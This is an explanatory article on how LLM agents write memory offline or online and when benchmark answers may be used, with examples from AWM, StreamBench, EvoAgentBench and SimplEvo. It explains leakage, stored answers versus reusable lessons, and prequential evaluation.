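# Offline and online memory induction for LLM agents: when benchmark answers may be used to write memory

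## How an agent's memory is written, and what a benchmark's answers are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, such as querying a database, clicking a button or running code. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and picks the next one, until the task is over. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of self-improving agents, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) call everything around the model the "harness": the tools, the text that goes into each call, the stored memory and the code that connects them. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did in one attempt.

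Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and by default an agent retains nothing from one task to the next. Memory remedies this without retraining. It consists of entries, such as text, worked cases, workflows or code, that are stored outside the weights and that the harness gives to the agent on later tasks. Memory induction is the process of turning past attempts or demonstrations into these entries. If an entry is wrong, someone can delete it.

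Researchers test whether a memory helps by running the agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a hidden way of checking the results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to this customer, reads a policy document and calls tools that read and change a database. Each task has an annotation, hidden from the agent, that lists the database changes a correct agent would make and any facts the replies must contain. When the conversation ends, a script computes r = r_action × r_output. The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database and 0 otherwise, and r_output is 1 if the replies contain the required facts and 0 otherwise. A single wrong booking therefore reduces the score to zero.

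The reference answer, the hidden test and the success verdict computed from them are all forms of the benchmark's ground truth. Ground truth can be imperfect. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can score 1 while breaking the policy, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. The larger difficulty is that a working airline has no such ground truth, because nobody writes down the correct final database before the customer calls.

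### The memory loop

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop general enough to cover most memory systems. In it, xₜ is the t-th task and Mₜ is the memory at that moment.

1. The agent answers: ŷₜ = F(xₜ, Mₜ). Here F is the model plus whatever picks the relevant entries out of memory. For an exam question ŷₜ is a short answer; for an agent with tools it is the whole trajectory.
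2. A signal fₜ arrives, with some information about how the attempt went.
3. An update rule U produces the next memory: Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = h(xₜ, ŷₜ, fₜ) is a new entry made from the task, the attempt and the signal.

U can be as plain as appending mₜ to a file. Other systems summarise old entries, or throw some out to make room.

The signal fₜ goes into Mₜ₊₁, which plays no part in answering xₜ, so as long as this order holds, a signal about a task can only help with later tasks. A task is scored if its result counts towards the reported number. Leakage means that information about a scored task's answer reaches the agent before it answers that task. In this loop, leakage can happen only if the order is broken or a later task is so similar to an earlier one that its answer is already in memory.

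### Five signals, from strongest to weakest

Almost everything in dispute concerns fₜ. Take an invented airline task. A customer opens with "I need to cancel a booking", which is the kind of opening message used in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), where it leaves out all account details and success conditions. She turns out to have two bookings, 12 and 17. She would rather cancel 12, or 17 if the rules forbid that. Booking 12 is on the cheapest fare, which the policy does not let the agent cancel. The agent never looks at the fare and cancels 12. After that attempt, the process that writes memory might receive any of the following:

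1. The full reference answer: cancel booking 17, leave 12 alone.
2. A correct/incorrect verdict, which here is "incorrect" and nothing else. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, settled on this signal partly because full answers cost too much to collect in use, while a thumbs-up button is easy to add.
3. Live environment feedback, meaning error messages, tool outputs and the resulting state. Here the tool replies that it has cancelled booking 12, which looks like success.
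4. Self-graded feedback: the agent's own model, or another LLM, rereads the trajectory and gives a verdict without ground truth. It may notice the fare rule or it may not.
5. Nothing beyond the attempt itself.

The misleading tool message is realistic, because the tools in τ-bench enforce only some of the rules. They return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but they don't stop an agent from charging for the wrong number of bags. Such an environment reliably reports invalid calls but only sometimes reports policy violations. So the ranking describes how closely each signal is tied to the right answer, but it doesn't guarantee which signal will be more accurate on a given task. In this task, a careful self-grader would be more accurate than the environment's feedback.

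On average, though, measurements do show this ordering. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five training tasks and five test tasks. Every group has company rules that the model could not know beforehand. Each training task exposes some of the rules, and the test tasks recombine them. An agent worked through the training tasks with one kind of signal and wrote what it had learned into a file, which a fresh agent then used on the test tasks. Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

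| Model | No memory | Training questions only | Scores for its own attempts | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

The order is the same for all four models. The agents with "questions only" could still explore the business environment, so that column is closest to live environment feedback. Agents in the "scores" column got somewhat more information than a bare verdict, because the grader awarded points for parts of a task and the agent had three rounds. Some differences between columns are small compared with the spread of five to nine points across task groups. For DeepSeek, "questions only" and "scores" differ by one point.

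### When memory is written, and from what

Offline induction runs the loop on a separate set of tasks before the test, usually freezes the resulting memory, and then uses it to answer every scored task. Online induction runs the loop on the scored tasks themselves, so earlier tasks affect later ones. An online run may start with an empty memory or, in a warm start, with one written offline.

Memory can be written offline or online, and either can be done with or without the benchmark's answers. *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), an influential early system, used annotated training examples offline and an LLM judge online. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) also worked online without ground truth, with the model updating its memory during the test. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) wrote memory offline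 from execution results alone. StreamBench works online and follows each answer with a ground-truth verdict on whether it was correct.

| | With ground truth | Without ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** (before the test) | AWM, offline version (Wang and colleagues) | ACE without labels (Zhang and colleagues) |
| **Online** (during the test) | StreamBench (Wu and colleagues) | Dynamic Cheatsheet (Suzgun and colleagues) |

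Researchers have changed each of these two choices while keeping the method, which is the best evidence that the choices are separate. Zhang and colleagues ran ACE in all four cells on the same financial tasks. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) moved existing systems from one cell to another. ReasoningBank normally updates its memory after every test task, using an LLM judge's verdict, but in this paper it wrote its memory once, offline, from training trajectories and their true outcomes. The paper also gave the true outcomes to AWM's offline version. Readers therefore can't tell from a method's name which cell a result belongs to, since even in the original AWM paper "AWM" could mean either of two cells.

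Not all current papers state clearly which setting they use. *AgentStream* (2026), for example, does: its agents work through a stream of tasks and learn only from execution outcomes and self-evaluation, and it states that no ground-truth labels are available at test time. The survey by Zhou and colleagues treats timing, the source of feedback and the form of feedback as separate dimensions, and argues that comparisons of gains must account for such conditions.

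The table doesn't show which tasks the ground truth comes from. "With ground truth" covers labels for unscored training tasks, for scored tasks the agent has already answered, and for the task it is currently working on, which are very different things to give an agent.

### A lesson and a stored answer

Go back to the customer with bookings 12 and 17, and suppose the memory writer gets the full reference answer. It could write either of these entries:

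- "Check the fare class before cancelling; the cheapest fare cannot be cancelled."
- "For this customer, cancel booking 17."

The stored answer and the lesson are both true, and both come from the same attempt and signal. If the identical task comes up again, the stored answer almost guarantees a pass because the agent doesn't have to look anything up. The lesson makes a pass likely, but the agent still has to find the two fares and act on them. For a new customer with bookings 31 and 44, the lesson is as useful as before, while the stored answer is useless. The stored answer could also do harm if the first customer returns about something else and it leads the agent to cancel booking 17.

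A benchmark score can hide whether an agent's memory holds answers or lessons. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an agent without memory solves 50% of tasks and that one test task in five repeats an earlier one. Stored answers raise the success rate to 100% on the repeats and leave it at 50% on the rest, for a total of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60%. Lessons that raise the success rate to 60% on every task, repeats included, give the same total. On a set of entirely new tasks, however, the agent with stored answers drops back to 50%, while the agent with lessons stays at 60%.

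A benchmark can repeat a task without copying it word for word. The airline experiments in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* paired each of 50 tasks with four simulated personalities, making 200 episodes. This is a sensible way to test how an agent communicates, but if memory carried over between episodes in such a design, a stored answer like "cancel booking 17" could be correct in all four episodes of the same task.

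Wei and colleagues draw the same contrast with a quadratic equation: an agent can recall the roots of one equation or recall the quadratic formula. They also found that their memory method, ReMem, gained more on datasets whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reusable methods would produce this pattern because they help more when tasks share a structure, but near-answers would produce it too.

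In GDPevo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview wrote a memory from five court-administration tasks and their reference answers. With that memory, it scored 73.9% on the same five tasks but 39.8% on five new ones, below the 48.4% it scored on the new tasks without memory. The entries were rules that had lost their conditions, not specific details such as booking numbers. Several training answers happened not to include certain fees, and the model listed those fees as ones never to charge. In a medical task group, the memory held something closer to a stored answer. One training patient with mildly low potassium and no heart symptoms needed a follow-up at 08:00. A test patient with lower potassium and an irregular heartbeat needed urgent escalation and a follow-up at 18:00, so reusing the remembered time gave the wrong answer.

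Zhou and colleagues picked these cases to diagnose failures, and they are not typical. Over all 24 groups, memory written from reference answers raised the same DeepSeek model's score by about five points. The cases do show that lessons and stored answers are two ends of a scale. Designers can move entries towards lessons, the useful end, as AWM does by replacing "dry cat food" with a slot for any product name. A rule with its conditions missing falls somewhere in between, but looks like a lesson to anyone reading the file.

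### Four views on using the answers

There are four main views on how a researcher who has the ground truth for every task in a benchmark may use it.

- **Unscored tasks only.** She may use any amount of ground truth to write memory, so long as it comes from tasks outside the scored set and the memory is frozen before the test.
- **Reveal after prediction.** She may show the agent the ground truth for a scored task once its answer to that task is fixed, and let the memory carry what it learned into later tasks.
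- **Deployment signals only.** She may write memory only from what the agent would have in real use, such as tool outputs, error messages and its own judgement.
- **Upper bound only.** She may even use the answer to the task in progress, for example to decide whether the agent should try again, provided that she reports the result as a ceiling and not as the agent's performance.

Much of the disagreement is over what the score should measure and whether the agent would get the same feedback in real use. The score could measure how well a finished memory transfers to new tasks, how fast an agent learns from corrections, how well it would do on its own, or the most that better feedback could improve its results. Each choice makes a different view seem obviously right. As for feedback, if an airline supervisor reviews every cancellation the next morning, there is a verdict after each answer,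 and a benchmark that reveals verdicts in the same order is a fair model. If the airline's agent only ever sees tool messages, the same benchmark gives it help it won't have in use.

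## Writing memory before the test from tasks that are not scored

An airline that wants to give its booking agent a memory can usually write it from cases with known correct outcomes. It may have closed cases in which a supervisor corrected the outcome, or it can pay an expert to label ten onboarding tasks before the agent goes live. People who would allow ground truth only from unscored tasks see a benchmark's training set as equivalent to these cases. They consider its labels ordinary supervision, like the labelled photographs used to train an image classifier, and would let the memory use them in any form, whether full answers, verdicts or human demonstrations.

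Using the answers to unscored tasks to write memory is harmless because the memory is frozen before the test. Once the update rule U in the memory loop stops, the agent attempts every scored task with the same memory, which depends only on training tasks. If the scored tasks are a fair sample of future tasks, the average score is an unbiased estimate of how often the agent will succeed on new tasks with this memory. No feedback from a scored task reaches the memory, so there is no need to decide which feedback is realistic. The order of the scored tasks doesn't matter, and anyone can rerun a single task under the same conditions.

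Labels can influence a memory without appearing in it, so the rule also has to cover how a memory is selected. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher writes five useless memories and measures each one's effect on the test score with a standard error of five points. If the errors are independent, the memory with the best test score will seem to help by about six points on average, even though it does nothing. The usual remedy is to use a third set of tasks, the validation set, to decide which version to keep and when to stop writing.

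Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested whether gains from harness evolution carry over to new tasks. In harness evolution, an LLM repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, tools and memory based on its results on a set of tasks. Earlier papers had let a benchmark's unit tests guide the rewriting and then reported scores on the same benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work in a command line, this procedure raised the average success rate of three models from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then split the benchmark, using 45 tasks to guide the rewriting, 10 to choose the best harness and 34 for the score. The average gain was 0.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained nothing and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

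Wang, Zhu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the tasks that guided the search. The results are consistent with overfitting but don't prove it, since the gain on the full set was only about two points and a single task out of 34 counts for almost three. Still, without the split they couldn't have checked whether that gain would carry over to new tasks.

### Agent Workflow Memory, offline and online

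AWM, from Wang, Mao and colleagues, is a simple example of the offline recipe. It works on websites, and its memory entries are workflows, meaning short routines that recur across tasks.

1. The researchers group the training examples by website. Each example holds an instruction and the correct sequence of actions.
2. All the examples for one website go into a single prompt. The prompt tells a language model to extract routines that several tasks share, each at least two steps long, and to replace specific values with named slots.
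3. The software splits the reply into separate workflows and stores them. One Amazon workflow types {search-term} into the search box, clicks "Go", clicks "Sort by" and picks {sort-option}.
4. The agent receives these workflows with every test task. The memory no longer changes.

The online version keeps the induction step but needs no training examples. The agent attempts the first test task with no workflows in memory. If the LLM judge accepts the attempt, the model turns the trajectory into workflows and adds them to the memory for the next task. Otherwise it stores nothing. If the judge wrongly accepts an attempt, the model may store a faulty workflow.

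Wang, Mao and colleagues compared the two versions on Mind2Web, a benchmark of human demonstrations on real websites. Its three test sets cover new tasks on websites from the training set, new websites, and new domains, such as social media when the training examples come from shopping. A step succeeds if the agent picks both the right page element and the right action. The table gives the percentage of successful steps with GPT-4. The baseline, MindAct, has no workflow memory, and the last row shows a warm start.

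| | New tasks, known websites | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 36.2 | 30.1 | 18.6 |
| AWM offline | 45.1 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| AWM online | 43.6 | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| AWM offline, then online | 44.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 |

These figures are out of date, as is GPT-4, and even the best run completed only 4.8% of whole tasks without an error. AWM's lead over MindAct overstates what the workflows contributed, because AWM used a different prompt format, taken from a system called Synapse. With GPT-3.5 on known websites, MindAct scored 17.4, Synapse with retrieved training examples scored 30.6, and AWM offline scored 34.6, four points more than Synapse.

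Comparing the two AWM versions is more informative. Offline memory scores 1.5 points higher than online memory on known websites, about the same on new websites and 2.9 points lower on new domains. On known websites, the offline version learns from correct demonstrations, while the online version learns from the agent's own attempts, some of which are wrong. On new domains, the demonstrations cover other websites. The offline agent received workflows picked at random from the whole training set, while the online agent wrote workflows from the websites it was being tested on. Training and test tasks can also differ, to a lesser degree, within one website. For example, the training examples may show how to buy things on Amazon while the test tasks involve applying for a job there.

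So the reversal probably has more to do with where the experience came from than with when the agent wrote it down. A later experiment in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supports this. They divided Mind2Web's training demonstrations among 20 simulated users and wrote all memory offline. They varied how often a user's own memory covered the website of the test task, and measured how much adding the other users' memories helped. With no coverage, the added memories raised step success by 4.10 points. With coverage of about half, they raised it by 1.30 points, and with almost full coverage they made no difference (−0.13). Only the relevance of the user's own experience changed, while timing and labels stayed the same.

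The warm start never beat the better of the two versions, and on new websites it scored below both, although it should have combined their strengths. Wang, Mao and colleagues suspect that the offline workflows made the online ones worse.

### Correct pages in the "online" run

AWM's online run on Mind2Web had more access to ground truth than its description suggests. Mind2Web doesn't use a live browser. According to *Region4Web* (2026), it ties each action in a demonstration to a stored snapshot of the page at that step. The agent therefore sees the result of the correct action, whatever it did. For example, if the human demonstrator clicked "Flights" and the agent clicks "Hotels", the agent next sees the recorded flights page, whereas a live website would show it hotels.

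*Web Agents with World Models* (2024), which used AWM's code to compute its Mind2Web scores, describes the same procedure of scoring each step independently and giving the agent the correct history. AWM's own online run almost certainly worked this way, since the recordings contain no other pages to show the agent.

The agent sees the flights page only after its first click, so the page helps only with the rest of the task. It also affects memory, because the judge and the workflow writer receive pages from the correct path even when the agent's own actions would have led elsewhere. All the agents in the table were given correct pages while they were being scored, but only the online versions could also write memory from the test tasks' pages. This may account for some of the online versions' lead on new domains, though the published scores don't show how much.

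An experiment labeled "online" can use even more ground truth than that. In an online experiment by Hu and colleagues, also on Mind2Web, an attempt entered memory only if at least half of its steps matched the ground-truth demonstration. Even so, the online scores were well below the offline ones. In a separate offline test, they replaced the human demonstrations with agents' own attempts at the same training tasks. Step success fell by 5.90 points with shared memory and by 1.53 points with each user's own memory.

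### EvoAgentBench: shared procedures, separate tasks

*EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks from four domains: web research, algorithmic programming, software repair and office work. Each test task must share a procedure with some training task but must not be the same task. This is because even a good memory would look useless if the training and test tasks had nothing in common, while stored answers could be mistaken for lessons if the tasks were too similar.

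To apply the rule, they first ran three models on a pool of 2,605 tasks. Another LLM read the trajectories and reference answers and extracted "Abilities", which are reusable procedures with a note on when to apply them. For example, in a programming task about rotating a long string, the agent compared every rotation one by one, which was too slow for the hidden tests. The Ability is to double the string and search it in linear time, which also works for other problems of this kind. LLM judges and human experts then merged Abilities that described the same operation. A task could enter the test set only if at least one of its Abilities also occurred in a related training task.

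The curators had to read test answers to build such a split, so the benchmark specifies who may see what:

| | Curators | Memory methods | Anchor Skill | Agent during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts and verdicts | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Training trajectories | yes | yes, their own | yes | only through memory |
| Ability labels of training tasks | yes | no | yes | no |
| Test prompts | yes | during the test | during the test | during the test |
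| Test answers and trajectories | yes | no | no | no |
| Ability labels of test tasks | yes | no | yes | no |

Anchor Skill is a reference condition that loads instructions the curators' pipeline wrote from training tasks. It selects them by the test task's Ability label, which comes from an extractor that had read the test answer. Under a strict reading, Anchor Skill therefore breaks the rule that memory may come only from unscored tasks. Gao and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not a deployable method.

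The benchmark measures the average transfer gain of a method m:

Δₘ = (1/|D_test|) × Σ (rₘ(x) − r₀(x)), summed over all test tasks x in D_test.

rₘ(x) is the agent's score on task x with the memory, and r₀(x) is the same agent's score without it. The experiments tested three automatic methods. Memento retrieves the most similar training case. ReasoningBank retrieves strategies that a model has distilled from earlier attempts. GEPA uses the training tasks to improve a single prompt, which the agent then uses for every test task. Each method ran in two agent harnesses, OpenClaw and Nanobot, with three models. The table gives the gain in percentage points, with the four domains weighted equally.

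| Setting | Score without memory | Memento | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Anchor Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenClaw | 37.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 | −1.7 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Nanobot | 37.8 | −6.2 | +5.7 | +4.2 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, OpenClaw | 51.8 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +2.8 | +9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Nanobot | 46.6 | +2.8 | +2.3 | +4.3 | +11.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, OpenClaw | 38.6 | −4.2 | −1.5 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
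| Gemma-4-31B, Nanobot | 34.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +6.7 | +5.8 |

Correct training labels don't guarantee a useful memory. Every automatic method made the agent worse in at least one setting, and some domain scores changed more than the averages did. Memento's average loss of 6.2 points comes entirely from software repair, where success fell from 45.8% to 9.5%, while the other three domains each gained about four points. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, since the standard error of a single domain score is usually between three and six points.

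Anchor Skill improved the score in all 24 combinations of domain and setting, so the training tasks did contain something worth learning. The automatic methods failed to write it down well, to find the right entry, or both. This comparison can't separate the two causes, because Anchor Skill had both better text and privileged retrieval. The gains also may not generalize to an arbitrary set of tasks, because the curators kept only tasks that shared a procedure with others and preferred test tasks on which the models still had room to improve.

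### SimplEvo: train, freeze and test with a robot

SimplEvo, a method from November 2026, takes the same approach with robots. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) use GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, to control simulated robot arms directly from camera views. SimplEvo writes two memories for each task, such as inserting a peg into a hole.

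1. The model studies one training demonstration and writes a task memory. It lists the stages in order and describes what the finished job looks like, without any coordinates.
2. The model attempts up to 15 training episodes. After each one it receives the official result and rewrites a working memory of at most 32 kilobytes, with lessons on procedure, on recognising success and on recovering from errors.
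3. Both memories are then fixed, and the robot faces the test scenes without further rewriting.

The paper calls the second stage "online adaptation" because the memory changes from one episode to the next. It is still offline induction, since none of those episodes counts towards the reported score.

On the 510 test scenes of the EBench benchmark, the success rate was 46.7% with the task memory alone and 81.7% with the working memory added. On the RoboDojo benchmark, the frozen memory reached 69.63% on 50 test layouts per task, compared with an average of 58.53% over the training episodes. The training and test scenes differ, but part of the gap is expected because the training average includes early attempts, when the memory was nearly empty, while the test uses only the finished memory.

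Test scenes can share answers with training scenes even when the two sets are separate. Seven of EBench's 26 tasks keep the objects in the same layout in training and testing, and vary only things like the background, the instruction or the objects. In these tasks a stored coordinate can work as a stored answer, and the robot did reuse stored coordinates. On average, 66.1% of its movement targets lay within a centimetre of a position in memory, compared with 4.3% without the working memory. Success rose from 20.0% to 77.9% on these seven tasks and from 56.6% to 83.2% on the other 19, a gain less than half as large. The four tasks that need the most precision, where SimplEvo made its most striking gain (from 11.3% to 82.5%), are all among the seven with a fixed layout.

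But replayed coordinates can't explain all of the improvement. Fifteen of the tasks had both layouts that the robot had met in training and layouts that it had not. The working memory raised success from 73.8% to 83.1% on the familiar layouts. The gain was larger on the new layouts, from 63.1% to 87.5%, even though the memory's coordinates were least likely to fit there.

### Benchmarks without a training set

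The most practical objection to writing memory from unscored tasks is that many agent benchmarks have no training set. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, has only test tasks, so Wang, Mao and colleagues could run only the online version of AWM on it.

Researchers can make a training set by dividing the benchmark, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) built software for this in *SEAGym*. They took 80 training tasks, 35 validation tasks and 55 test tasks of the same kinds from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. A second test set had 80 questions on computer science and engineering, whereas the exam questions used for training were about mathematics and physics. Only one of the three methods they compared improved on the validation tasks and both test sets. They also found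 that a useful intermediate version could get worse with further updates, which is a good reason to use validation tasks to decide when to freeze.

Scoring fewer tasks makes the success rate noisier. A success rate of 63% has a standard error of about five points on 89 tasks and about eight on 34, although comparing two agents on the same tasks removes some of that noise. The result is also no longer comparable with published scores for the whole benchmark. To reduce the noise, a researcher can write memory from four fifths of the tasks, score the agent on the remaining fifth, and repeat this with a different fifth each time, until every task has been scored once using memory written without it. This requires writing memory five times, and the result measures the method rather than one particular memory.

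### Near-copies on both sides of a split

A random split can satisfy the rule and still put near-copies of the same task in both the training and test sets. WebArena generates several tasks from each task template. If a large benchmark has five tasks per template and a random half of all its tasks go into training, a given test task has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one of the other four tasks from its template is in the training set. Mind2Web has a related problem, even though its split is official. In *AdaptAgent*, a study of web agents that learn from one or two demonstrations, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) noted that Mind2Web's test set for known websites overlaps with its training set, and they amended the test set before using it.

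The remedy is to split by whatever makes tasks alike. All the tasks from one template go to the same side, and the same can be done for a website or a software repository. The drawback is that a split that removes every similarity also removes what a memory could legitimately transfer. EvoAgentBench is meant to keep the procedures and remove the copies. Gao and colleagues list three guarantees for their split: each test task shares an Ability with training tasks, each Ability in the test set also occurs in training, and each has training evidence to learn from. All three concern keeping the procedures, and none limits how similar two tasks may be.

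Reporting the gain separately for near and distant tasks removes the need for one perfect split. Mind2Web's three test sets allow this, as do SEAGym's two and EBench's familiar and new layouts. If a gain disappears when the layout or website changes, the memory probably held either answers or lessons too narrow to help elsewhere.

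## Revealing each answer after the agent has committed to its own

If an airline supervisor reviews every cancellation the next morning, the airline has no reason to freeze its agent's memory. It wants to know how quickly the agent stops making mistakes once corrections start to arrive, which a test with frozen memory can't measure. The second view on using benchmark answers suits this case because it lets the agent see each answer after committing to its own.

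The argument for allowing this is that the agent sees the label for task t only after answering, so the label can't have helped on that task, however much the agent learns from it afterwards. Every task is used first to test the agent and then to teach it, so nobody has to set training tasks aside. That makes the approach attractive for benchmarks without a training set, such as WebArena.

The usual score is the average over the whole stream of T tasks:

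A = (1/T) × Σ h(ŷₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the reference answer, and h is 1 if the agent's answer ŷₜ is correct and 0 otherwise. If the tasks arrive in random order from one large pool, A estimates the agent's average success rate across the successive versions of its memory, not its success rate with the final version.

The running score reflects how quickly an agent learns because it counts every task in the stream. For example, two hypothetical agents might both start at 50% and end at 70% over 1,000 tasks. If the first improves after 100 tasks, it scores 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 70 = 68%. If the second improves after 900, it scores 52%. Both would score 70% on a test of their final memories. However, an agent that starts at 68% and learns nothing also has a running score of 68%, so the score should be compared with that of the same model on the same stream without memory.

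### Predict, then update

The idea is much older than LLMs. The statistician Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, presented it as a general approach to statistical theory and called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". The procedure, as Dawid lays it out in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is a loop:

1. Use the first i observations to forecast observation i + 1.
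2. Observe the actual value.
3. Move on by one and repeat.
4. At the end, judge the whole series of forecasts against the outcomes.

Dawid calls the central rule "no peeping". Each forecast must come before its outcome, which makes the assessment unbiased. A second principle is that the assessment should depend only on the forecasts the system delivered. For an agent, this means that answers it would have given after seeing the label should not count toward its score.

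Cross-validation, in which a researcher writes memory from four fifths of the tasks and tests it on the rest, also keeps a task's own label out of its test. But two tasks can each help write the memory used to test the other. In a stream, a task can influence only the tests that come after it. The tutorial summary *Prequential Analysis* counts this as an advantage even for data with no natural order, since no two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast.

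Machine-learning researchers call the same loop "test-then-train", and *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) defines it in three steps: predict, measure the error once the true label is available, and update the model. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2022) points out that the resulting score is usually lower than one from a separate test set because it includes errors made when the model had barely started to learn. A common remedy is to average over a sliding window of recent tasks, which shows how good the learner has become.

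A high running score isn't always evidence of learning, though. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and repeats the last label it was given. On a dataset with 10,788 classes, it was right about 50% of the time because images of the same class tended to arrive together. Shuffling the stream removes this shortcut, but also any real change over time that a deployed agent would have to follow.

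### Full answers and right/wrong verdicts

Predict-then-update specifies when the agent receives ground truth, but not how much. The agent may see the full answer or only a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose the task is to pick one of 49 diagnoses. If the agent is right, the verdict is as informative as the full answer. If it is wrong, the full answer identifies the disease, while the verdict rules out one diagnosis and leaves 48. Online-learning theorists call learning from verdicts on one's own choices a bandit problem, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he played.

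An agent that is told only whether its answers are right has to produce a correct answer itself before its memory can hold one. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether language models can do this. The models sorted short texts into up to 150 categories and were told only whether each guess was right. Past episodes went into the prompt, and the weights never changed. On bank customers' questions with 77 categories, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy was measured on separate test questions, so early mistakes didn't lower it.

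The gains depended on the verdicts, and almost vanished when the researchers removed or inverted them. Prompts filled with correctly labelled examples still did better, and Monea and colleagues report that result as an upper bound. The gap was widest when the researchers made the categories hardest to guess by replacing their names with meaningless codes such as "label5". The models then learned much less from verdicts alone, but a single correct example per category brought them close to the upper bound.

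### StreamBench

StreamBench applies this kind of evaluation to LLM agents, and Wu and colleagues describe it as the first benchmark to do so across a diverse range of tasks. It turns seven existing datasets into streams of 750 to 2,147 tasks. After receiving a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for an incorrect one, the agent may change its prompt, memory, retrieval method or weights.

Users can rarely supply the exact program or the complete tool call, so Wu and colleagues left the study of full answers to later work, along with that of comments in ordinary language.

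The main method, Self-StreamICL, stores a task together with the agent's own answer only if the verdict is 1. For each new task, the agent retrieves the most similar stored cases (16 for most datasets) and reads them as worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. In DDXPlus, the agent makes a diagnosis from a patient profile; in HotpotQA, it answers questions by combining facts from several documents; and in DS-1000, it writes Python code.

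| Method | Examples in the prompt | DDXPlus | HotpotQA | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 52.85 | 48.49 | 37.70 |
| Few-shot | fixed, with reference answers | 60.98 | 53.11 | 33.33 |
| GrowPrompt | latest attempts, right and wrong, with verdicts | 55.10 | 51.38 | 33.77 |
| MemPrompt | retrieved attempts, right and wrong, with verdicts | 54.02 | 52.62 | 35.47 |
| Self-StreamICL | retrieved correct attempts only | 70.56 | 54.80 | 41.30 |

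These scores are now out of date. Even GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues added later, reached 92.01% on DDXPlus with the same method, up from 70.64%. The differences between datasets in the earlier scores are still informative. DDXPlus has 36 patients for each of its 49 diagnoses, so one verified case can help with many later ones. HotpotQA's questions have less in common, and the gain there was about six points, compared with eighteen on DDXPlus.

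The agent did better with its own answers than with reference answers, probably in large part because Self-StreamICL could choose which examples to use for each task. By the end of the DDXPlus stream, it had more than a thousand verified cases to choose from, while the few-shot examples were the same for every task.

The table also suggests that wrong attempts do harm, and Wu and colleagues tested this directly. They ran GrowPrompt and MemPrompt with only the correct past attempts, and again with only the incorrect ones. The agents consistently beat zero-shot when given correct attempts, but incorrect ones made them worse, sometimes worse than zero-shot, even though the prompt labeled each one as wrong. Monea and colleagues also found that their simplest method failed to learn until they dropped the wrong guesses.

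Evidence from somewhat newer models is more mixed. Wei and colleagues stored failed attempts in memory as well as successful ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a simple retrieval method solved 25% of the household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, down from 59% in their main experiment. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose from 74% to 76% on ALFWorld but fell from 46% to 27% on a set of simulated science experiments. ReMem, which prunes its own memory, lost at most nine percentage points in these cases.

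### Materials prediction with full answers

A wrong attempt is more useful if the right answer comes with it. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (Zhang and Tsuda, November 2026) uses this stronger signal. Its benchmark, MatMemBench, has 942 cases in 22 tasks, such as predicting how stiff a crystal is or which steps will synthesise a compound. Each task is its own stream of at most 48 cases. The model writes its prediction to a file, and the benchmark then reveals the true value and scores the prediction. The system may store the episode only after that. Cases are ordered by a hash of their identifiers, so the order doesn't depend on the answers.

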